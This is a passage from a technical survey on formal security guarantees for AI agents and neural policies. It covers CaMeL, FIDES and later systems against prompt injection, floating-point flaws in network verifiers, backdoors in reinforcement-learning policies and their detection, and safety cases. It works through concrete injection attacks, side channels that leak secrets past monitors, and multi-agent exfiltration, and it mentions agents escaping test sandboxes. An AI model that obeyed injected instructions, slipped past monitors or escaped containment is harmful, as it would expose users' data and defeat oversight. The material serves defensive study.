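Dongol's alternative, relative security, compares the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it reveals nothing to an attacker beyond what the imaginary one would. An injected "send your calendar" does not violate relative security, because the attacker could have learned the same information by requesting a meeting. No meeting request would have revealed a password reset code, so an injected "include the password reset code" does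 violate it.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2025, uses two language models. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. For the email task it might be:

1. emails = read_emails("Project X")
2. summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise these", emails)
3. send_email(manager, summary)

An interpreter runs the program and passes the emails to the quarantined model, which has no tools. An instruction injected into an email can change the summary, but it can't add an email or change the recipient. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). Untrusted data can choose among the program's existing branches but can't add new ones.

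An attacker can still redirect a fixed program's message if the program has to take the recipient from the data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address, and sends a message there. An attacker who posts a false address in the channel receives the message, even though the program ran as written. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. It calls these tags capabilities, but they describe data and don't grant access to a resource. Before each tool call, a hand-written rule checks the tags and permits or blocks the call.

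Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks and prompt injections. With its rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished but completed only 37.5% of the tasks. With the rules off, it completed 67% to 71%, depending on the language model, and five of 622 attacks succeeded.

Most of that resistance came from writing the program before reading any untrusted text. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that would not normally appear in the program. But two of the five successful attacks were among these 97. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. The file could then select any action without violating control-flow integrity.

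CaMeL comes with no proof that its label tracking is sound, and Garby and colleagues found that it isn't. Suppose a program must not reveal whether a bank balance exceeds some threshold. It sets two public variables, A and B, to true. If the balance is above the threshold, it sets A to false, and CaMeL marks A as secret. If A is still true, it sets B to false. It then sends an email if B is true. With a high balance, the program never changes B, so CaMeL doesn't mark B as secret and allows the email. With a low balance, no email is sent, so the recipient learns the answer either way. CaMeL's planner never reads the attacker's text and is unlikely to write such a program, but the interpreter is supposed to prevent the leak regardless of who wrote the program.

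CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) measured its average time per task at 81.7 seconds on 200 AgentDojo cases, compared with 6.3 seconds for an undefended agent and 10.3 seconds for the ToolFence system. ToolFence uses a language model to authorise a tool call only when the call doesn't match a plan made in advance.

### FIDES

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the language model choose its actions one at a time. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. This keeps the conversation trusted, and the model can still pass the variable to another tool.

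In the email task, the model fetches the emails and receives variable names such as "email 1 body". It calls a quarantined model to summarise the emails into another variable, then sends that variable to the manager. FIDES applies two main rules. A consequential action may go ahead only if the decision to take it came from trusted text, and data may go only to people allowed to read it. The second rule can block the user's own request. For example, if only the sender and recipients of each email may read it, and the manager received none of the emails, she is not allowed to receive the summary.

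Some tasks require the model to read the data. For example, when the task is to decide whether an email contains a meeting request, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no. An attacker may control the answer, but one bit is too little to carry an instruction.

The theorem behind FIDES is weaker than noninterference. It rules out copying secret data to a place where an attacker can read it, but an attacker who sees which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the data. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee because full noninterference would forbid almost every visible action after the agent has read a secret.

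With the rules on, the researchers judged that none of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded, while 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES with GPT-4o completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four AgentDojo settings. An ordinary agent completed 84% without the rules and 42% with them, so hiding data in variables recovered only a small part of the loss. FIDES did better with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model.

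### Successors in 2026

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in their own programming language, so their noninterference theorem applies to it. The agent first tries out its program in a simulated setting with trusted data, where it can correct mistakes without reading anything an attacker wrote. The program may "endorse" untrusted data, or declare it trusted. This weakens the integrity guarantee, but they prove that it does not weaken the confidentiality guarantee.

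*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) addresses agents with memory. An attacker's invoice might arrive on Monday and cause harm on Tuesday, when the user asks the agent to pay it. SPA stores each result with its labels and shows later planners only a description of the result. It also checks the entire plan before running any of it.

The systems ran on different tasks and language models, so the table is a poor basis for ranking them. The CaMeL and Randori rows cover only 16 banking tasks, and their margins of error are about 20 percentage points or more.

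| System | Test | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on | Successful attacks, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Banking, GPT-5.2 | 67% | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| FIDES | Four settings, GPT-4o | 61% | 50% | 0 |
| Randori | Banking, GPT-5.2 | – | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| SPA | AgentDojo | 53% | 29% | 0% |

Randori's higher score depends partly on endorsement. Without endorsement, the share of tasks completed fell from 75% to 62.5% with one language model and from 65% to 54% with another.

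Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks CaMeL's programs with a model checker before they run. It translates the program into a finite set of states, labels each with the tools called and the origin of their arguments, and tests a formula such as "always, if the agent sends a direct message, the recipient is trusted". The program that looks up Bob's address in a chat channel fails this test. The model checker returns the path that violates the formula, which the language model can use to repair the program. CaMeLoT can also check requirements about order, such as that every open security ticket is eventually closed. CaMeL's rules can't express these because CaMeL applies them to one call at a time. CaMeLoT sometimes rejects safe programs because its finite model allows a loop to repeat any number of times.

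Guarantees for single agents do not automatically extend to agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address as well. The first two agents treated this instruction as data. The second then included the summary in its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email. Each agent had followed its own program. The remedy is a separate channel for untrusted data between agents, and no attack in their benchmark succeeded with it. Only 0.2% of attacks succeeded when CaMeL was applied to each agent separately, so the benchmark would hardly have revealed the flaw.

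### Where these guarantees end

Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantee depends on someone writing correct and complete permission rules for each tool. Dongol shows how a reasonable rule can fail. Suppose every outgoing message needs the user's approval, and an approval permits the next message. The user approves a harmless reply, but before the agent sends it, an injected instruction makes the agent send private data instead. The attacker's message uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the real reply. Making each approval apply only to the exact text the user approved prevents this.

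A simpler rule is that once the agent reads any untrusted text, it loses every tool that an injection could use. Dongol proves that this makes every plan relatively secure, provided that each injection triggers a single call and the times at which the language model obeys an injection are fixed in advance. In the email task, however, the agent would lose the ability to send email before writing the summary. The theorem also requires a plan made before the agent reads anything untrusted, but most agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last one.

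An attacker can also do harm within the permissions. In the Project X task, the injected email can make the summary empty or false, and the manager will receive that summary from a trusted colleague. Both successful attacks on Randori were of this kind. The user asked the agent to pay a bill as described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file, and no label distinguishes the attacker's payment details from the real ones.

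Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found a similar weakness in agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Their planner writes a program in advance, with branches for many possible screens, and keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models that can look at the screen before each step. An attacker can't add a branch, but a fake cookie notice can steer the agent into an existing branch that clicks on a malicious link. Rules about tools help little here, because a click can do many different things.

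Side channels are routes for leaking information that the proof doesn't cover. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and network packet size. In Dongol's example with exact approvals, the monitor allows an injection's attempt to send a secret only if the secret equals the approved reply. The attacker receives the same single message either way, but it arrives one step earlier if they match. CaMeL has a different channel, because its interpreter retries after a failure and whether a run fails can depend on a secret. At one bit per run, 20 runs are enough to learn a bank balance of up to a million pounds to the nearest pound.

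All these proofs also assume that the agent can act only through the monitored tools. In 2026, agents at more than one AI company escaped test environments meant to isolate them, so this assumption needs its own evidence.

### Checking each output

If an agent produces a proof or a program, a separate tool can check it before anyone relies on it. Proof checkers such as Lean and Isabelle verify that each step of a proof follows from the previous ones by a small set of rules. Dongol's proofs are about 31,600 lines of Isabelle, but a reader who trusts the checker needs to study only the definitions and theorems.

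A language model doesn't have to be reliable to write proofs, because the checker discards invalid attempts, and a proof it accepts is as good as one by a careful mathematician. If the model finds a valid proof in 1% of attempts, 500 independent attempts produce at least one with a probability of about 99%.

A program verifier does the same for code. Suppose an agent has to write a new controller for the corridor robot, and the verifier must prove that the distance d never falls below 1 m. If sensor errors are at most 0.4 m, the verifier would accept "move forward if x > 2.5, otherwise stand still". It would also accept a program that never moves, unless the specification requires progress. Such gaps matter more in reinforcement learning because, if the agent earns a reward whenever the verifier accepts its program, training favours any program that passes, including a useless one or one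 that exploits a bug in the verifier.

The guarantee has the form "if the checker accepts y, then y satisfies P". It holds whichever policy produced y, so it gives no information about that policy. An agent that submits a verified controller might, for example, then delete the user's files. The output must also be checked before it has any effect, because some effects, such as sending an email, can't be undone, whereas rejecting a proof wastes only some computing time.

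Output checking can cover an agent's actions only if the agent submits them as a program, as CaMeLoT and the Scala system require. Each new program needs its own check, and the property being checked can be defined only in terms of things the checker represents, such as a recipient's label, so the check can't establish whether the recipient will misuse the message.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and co-authors proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which would extend such checks to an AI system's effects on the world. It has three parts: a world model that describes how actions change the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model. These correspond to the environments E, the property P and the procedure that connects them. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the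 Safeguarded AI programme to develop the approach.

Critics such as Andrew Dickson doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough. Suppose an AI system proposes a new drug and has to prove that the drug is safe. The world model would have to predict what the drug does in every patient's body, and a proof based on a simplified model of the body might miss a dangerous reaction. The specification would be just as hard to write, because it would have to define "safe" in terms of cells and molecules.

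Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow every behavior that is possible in the real world plus some that aren't, as the probability intervals in a robust shield do, and a proof that holds for all of them then also holds for the real world. It can also be limited to one field, like the simple equations of motion that were enough to find collisions in ACAS Xu.

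This reply is convincing where people know how wrong the model can be. Engineers can measure how far a wheel slips or how much a generator's output varies, and add a safety margin. For a drug with a new mechanism, or an agent that negotiates with people, nobody knows how large the margin should be, and one wide enough to be safe might rule out every useful action. The email task is easier because its world model contains only a mailbox, an address book and a few tools, all software that people wrote and can inspect.

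## Checking a claimed guarantee

A developer who calls a policy "formally verified" may have proved something much narrower than a buyer assumes. An auditor can find out how much has been proved by taking five steps in order:

1. **Restate the claim with its quantifiers.** Write down the environments E, the attackers A, the property P, and whether P holds with certainty or with a stated probability and confidence. The order of "every" and "some" matters. For every floor, some threshold would keep the corridor robot safe, but no single threshold is safe on every floor, because a slip can be of any length.
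2. **List the assumptions.** Include those built into the tools, such as perfect sensors, a memoryless policy or exact arithmetic. Ask also whether P is what people actually want.
3. **Confirm that the deployed system is the one analysed.** The weights, the processing of inputs, any shield and the arithmetic all have to match. The safety proof for ACAS Xu, for example, covers only the version that rounds its inputs to a grid.
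4. **Check the proof independently.** Use a program other than the one that found it.
5. **Test where the assumptions are weakest.** Another thousand runs on a dry floor would add little to the robot's safety proof, whereas ten moves on a wet one could refute an assumption.

The table applies this to the corridor robot. Each claim depends on the ones above it.

| Claim | Assumption | Evidence | What would break it |
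|---|---|---|---|
| The robot moves only at readings above 2.5 m | The robot runs the verified network, and rounding errors are tiny | Matching file fingerprints, a checked proof, a bound on rounding | New weights, or a faulty conversion to other hardware |
| It moves only when the wall is more than 2.1 m away | The sensor is off by at most 0.4 m | Comparison with a more accurate instrument | A glass wall, or an attacker who controls the sensor |
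| Every move ends more than 1.1 m from the wall | A move covers at most 1 m | Measured moves on the floors in use | A wet floor |
| The robot never comes nearer than 1 m | It starts at least 1 m away, and nothing else moves it or the wall | A check at switch-on, and the proof by induction | Somebody pushes the robot |

Mistakes at step 3 are easy to miss. *TorchLean* (2026) notes that a certificate can be valid but apply to the wrong computation, either because the wrong network was exported or because the verified network treats the edges of an image differently from the intended one. To address this, TorchLean defines the network once, in the Lean proof assistant, and uses that definition for both running and verifying it. The proof still doesn't cover the low-level routines that do the arithmetic.

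### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verifiers model a network as computing with real numbers. Deployed networks instead use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of every operation to a fixed number of significant digits (about seven in single precision and sixteen in double).

Rounding hardly matters for the corridor robot. At readings near 2.5 m, single precision rounds by about a ten-millionth of a metre, and the robot's rule has a margin of 0.1 m. But the error can become dangerous if the software adds 40 million to each reading and later subtracts it, as might happen when converting between coordinate systems. These steps cancel out in real arithmetic, but single-precision numbers of that size are 4 apart, so every reading between 2 and 6 m becomes 4 m. At a reading of 2.1 m, the true distance can be 1.7 m, and the robot then drives to 0.7 m from the wall.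 A verifier that assumes real arithmetic would still report "holds".

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found such false proofs for ordinary image classifiers. They started with images for which the verifier MIPVerify had proved that no small change could alter the classification. They darkened each image until the proof only just succeeded, then searched for a small change that made the running network classify it differently. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of running each network, and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. One method of calculation, which is faster but less accurate than the others, accounted for 32 of these.

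The darkened images were chosen to lie at the edge of what the verifier could prove. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) later reported violations around unaltered test images, within their certified radius. Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a budget of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 still guarantees nothing, because in some networks the numerical error is much larger than that margin.

### When the order of additions matters

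Floating-point sums can depend on the order of the additions. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. The order of additions inside a network depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and it can vary from run to run.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built image classifiers that exploit these details. With the same weights and software library, one of them classified 98.11% of test images correctly when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, and 0.11% when it handled one at a time.

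The researchers then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, the basis of the contest winner α,β-CROWN. All ten missed the hidden behaviour in two of the networks. A change of precision triggers the behaviour in one network, and certain rare orders of addition trigger it in the other. The behaviour never appeared in the second network in any environment the researchers tried, but a sound verifier should still have found it. Some verifiers detected an easier version, which the researchers attribute to luck.

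Szász and colleagues also prove that bounds that enclose the real-valued output can fail to enclose the deployed network's output. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the deployed network still rounds. If the deployment always uses the same precision and order of operations, a verifier that follows them step by step can give sound bounds. Covering every possible order is probably much harder, and Szász and colleagues offer no tool for it.

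### Adding rounding to the proof

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, accounts for rounding in a fast kind of certificate. Suppose a network's highest score exceeds another by a margin m, and L limits how fast this margin can change with the input. In real arithmetic, no change of size ε or less can reverse the two scores if

m > Lε.

With rounding, the condition becomes

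m > Lε + e,

where e bounds the rounding errors at the input itself and at every other input within ε. Increasing L can't replace e, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

Murray first tested an older certifier that uses only the first condition. This certifier had been verified with a proof assistant and calculates in exact arithmetic. For three normally trained networks, Murray found no false certificates for test images at the usual values of ε. But an attacker who chooses the weights can cause false certificates. In one network altered this way, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false, although the change had lowered the network's accuracy by less than two percentage points.

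The new check rejected every certificate known to be false. On handwritten digits, it lowered the share of test images that were both certified and correctly classified from 95.4% to 95.2%. On colour photographs, it lowered the share from 36% to 17%, or to 28% with additional measurements before deployment. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the program that issues the certificates is separate and unverified.

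All three studies concern image classifiers, but a policy that picks the action with the highest score does the same arithmetic. An auditor should ask who chose the weights. If the developer trained the network and its internal values are moderate, rounding is unlikely to invalidate a proof that has some margin. A network from an untrusted source needs an analysis that accounts for rounding.

Another option is to avoid floating-point numbers. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes, so that each result can be rounded back to its exact value. Verification can then be both sound and complete, but methods for training such networks well are less developed.

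### Proofs that a separate program can confirm

Verifiers are large programs written for speed, and even the leading ones made mistakes in the 2026 contest. Running the network on a counterexample is enough to confirm it. When a verifier reports that a property holds, it can also output a proof for a much simpler program, the proof checker, to confirm.

Suppose a verifier has to show that the corridor robot stands still at every reading x up to 2.4 m. It assumes that the output y is positive and derives a contradiction in each of the two cases for the ReLU's output r:

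- If the ReLU is active, then y = r − 0.5, r = x − 2 and x ≤ 2.4. Adding these three lines gives y ≤ −0.1.
- If it is inactive, then r = 0 and y = −0.5.

In a larger network, the verifier may have to multiply each line by some number before adding them together. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints is contradictory. Finding the right cases and multipliers can take hours, but checking them requires only multiplication and addition.

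The Marabou verifier gained the ability to produce checkable proofs in 2022. In the tests in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), the check failed for 77 of the individual cases, probably because of numerical errors in the verifier. The checker was part of Marabou and used floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement that avoids floating-point errors and has a formally verified core.

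*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) writes proofs in a standard format that an independent checker can verify with exact arithmetic. Over 99% of its proofs passed. PICID gave one wrong answer in the evaluation, and the proof for that answer showed which steps could have caused the error.

These proofs do not cover everything the auditor needs. PICID simplifies each query before it starts recording the proof, so a mistake in the simplification would go unnoticed. The proofs also apply to the real-valued network and do not address the rounding problem. Few verifiers can produce them, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes their size as an obstacle to wider use. Without a checkable proof, an auditor can run a second verifier that uses a different method. This gives weaker assurance, because both tools may share a mistaken assumption about the network.

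### Backdoors planted in training

Training a good policy is expensive, so many users use one that somebody else trained. Anyone who can tamper with the training environment or the rewards can plant a backdoor, so that the policy behaves normally until a particular trigger appears and then acts as the attacker wants. For example, a self-driving car might ignore stop signs with a certain sticker nearby. Ordinary tests won't reveal the backdoor, because the trigger practically never occurs by chance.

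A proof about the trained network still holds for the inputs it covers. For the corridor robot, the proof can cover every possible reading. A policy that receives camera images has too many possible inputs for a proof to cover them all, so a trigger may be among those left out.

In 2022, Bharti and co-authors proposed a provable way to clean the observations instead of the policy. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) describe the method in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*. The defender records observations in a clean environment and calculates the directions in which they vary, which form the "safe subspace". At run time, the defender projects each observation onto this subspace, discarding everything outside it.

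Suppose a robot has two distance sensors that always agree in clean runs. The safe subspace is the line where the two readings are equal. If a trigger makes the sensors read 2 m and 3 m, the projection changes both readings to 2.5 m, which removes the disagreement before the readings reach the policy.

The guarantee assumes that the trigger lies outside the safe subspace. A trigger inside it, such as both sensors reading exactly 2.37 m, passes through the projection unchanged. Vyas and colleagues tested a trigger of this kind in the video game Breakout. They used a missing tile in the wall of tiles, which looks normal but can't occur there in actual play. The projection had removed the trigger used by Bharti and co-authors, a white square in a corner of the screen, but it failed to remove the missing tile, and the agent's score did not recover. The cleaning procedure also took several days,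 longer than training the agent.

### Detecting backdoors at run time

Other defences monitor the agent's behaviour and raise an alarm when it looks unusual. The evidence for them is empirical. Vyas and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of a policy in a grid world. The best classifier detected up to 92% of episodes with a trigger, with 3% false alarms.

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) looks for active backdoors without access to the policy's internals. It fits a statistical model to 20,000 episodes recorded in a clean environment, then scores each step during operation by how poorly it matches the recorded behaviour. Averaged over seven games, a step with an active backdoor scored higher than a normal step about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

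Against a recent backdoor attack on Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75% of the affected steps and raised false alarms on 10% of the normal ones. This is much better than chance but far from a guarantee. If 1% of all steps were affected, only about 7% of the alarms would be genuine. Guo and Huang prove that affected steps score higher on average under their assumptions, but an individual affected step could still look normal. They also tested an attacker who knows the defence. In two games, this attacker could not keep the backdoor effective and hidden while the policy still played well, though another strategy might succeed.

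*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) checks for lasting shifts in how often the policy chooses each action. After several suspicious steps in a row, it replaces the policy's action half of the time with the usual action for that moment. The table shows average results. The "Safe subspace" results come from Yu, Yin and colleagues' own test of Bharti and co-authors' method.

| Task | No defence, no trigger | No defence, trigger | Safe subspace, trigger | BehaviorGuard, trigger |
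|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout (points) | 445 | 33 | 221 | 518 |
| Seaquest (points) | 1,663 | 141 | 825 | 1,656 |
| Sumo wrestling (games won) | 33% | 16% | – | 37% |

BehaviorGuard restored normal performance in all three tasks and had little effect when there was no trigger. The safe subspace reduced the Breakout score from 445 to 212 when there was no trigger.

The replacement actions can be unsafe even when average scores are good, because BehaviorGuard picks them by the number of steps since the start and ignores the current state. If the corridor robot usually starts 8 m from the wall, its usual sixth action is to drive forward. A robot that started 1.5 m away would then end up 0.5 m from the wall. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested attackers who try to keep the shift small. A new opponent or an updated policy may also require recalibration.

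### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be found efficiently. Their two main results differ in what the auditor can examine.

If an auditor can only submit inputs and read the outputs, an attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which nobody can produce without the secret key. To find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, the auditor would have to break the signature scheme.

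The second result holds even if the auditor can read all the weights and the training data. It covers certain networks with a single hidden layer of random features, where the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. Telling a tampered network from an untampered one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. No one has proved whether tampering can be hidden this well in the deep networks that reinforcement learning normally produces.

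A policy with a finite set of actions is a classifier of observations, so the first result applies to it, and no feasible amount of testing can rule out a backdoor in a policy from an untrusted source. The second result also limits verifiers. An attacker can alter a network so that every input has a nearby input that changes the output, while the altered network stays indistinguishable from a robust one. A sound verifier will never certify the altered network. If a fast, sound verifier certified the robust network, it would tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. A fast, sound verifier must therefore leave even the robust network undecided.

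In 2024, Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their methods require the correct answers to follow a simple pattern, such as a linear function. For a linear function, the correct answer at x is the average of the correct answers at x − r and x + r, for any r. The defender picks r at random and averages the model's answers at those two points instead of querying it at x, so a trigger in x has no effect. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs and both points look like typical inputs, both answers are correct at least 98% of the time. Repeating this with new values of r makes the result more reliable.

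This is hard to apply to policies. Averaging fails near the threshold where the corridor robot's correct action changes abruptly, and in most tasks nobody knows the correct action in advance. A shield computed from a separate model is often more practical, because its guarantee also covers a policy with a backdoor.

### What the standards require

None of the three best-known documents makes a formal proof compulsory for a learned policy.

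The closest international standard is ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, which explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The properties it covers include stability (the output stays the same throughout a set of inputs) and reachability (which states a system can get into). Developers who follow the standard will produce proofs, but it is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it.

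The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate and to verify that the trained model is stable and robust under those conditions. They must then verify the converted version that runs on the aircraft (step 3 of the audit). EASA accepts evidence from formal methods as well as from testing. The guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning, but EASA left reinforcement learning for later. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications that build on this guidance.

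Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their lifetime. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article doesn't mention formal proof or set a numerical threshold, so a developer could comply through testing alone.

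### Combining proofs and tests in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A proof can establish that the smaller claims together imply the main one, but tests and measurements have to show that the smaller claims are true.

For the corridor robot, the main claim might be that it comes closer than 1 m to the wall in at most 0.2% of runs. The proof rules this out for every run where the sensor is off by at most 0.4 m and no move exceeds 1 m. One team compares the sensor with a more accurate instrument in 3,000 independent runs and finds no error above 0.4 m. Another team measures the moves in 3,000 other runs and finds none longer than 1 m. Each team can be 95% confident that its assumption fails in at most 0.1% of runs. Together,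 they can be at least 90% confident that at most 0.2% of runs break either assumption, and therefore that the robot comes too close to the wall in at most 0.2% of runs.

Watching 3,000 complete runs for violations would have given a limit of 0.1% directly. The proof is still useful because the measurements remain valid when the policy changes. If the robot still operates in the same conditions after retraining, the developer needs only a new proof, but would have to repeat the direct test in full. The proof also shows what to monitor in operation. For example, a move of 1.1 m is a warning even if the robot was far from the wall.

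These measurements cover only naturally occurring errors. If an attacker might control the sensor, the safety case needs a separate argument for the 0.4 m limit, such as one based on a second sensor that the attacker can't reach. The safety case also needs evidence that the robot runs the verified network and that rounding can't invalidate the proof. If the robot later slips on a freshly mopped floor, the operator can trace which claims depended on the 1 m limit and withdraw them until somebody verifies a new threshold.
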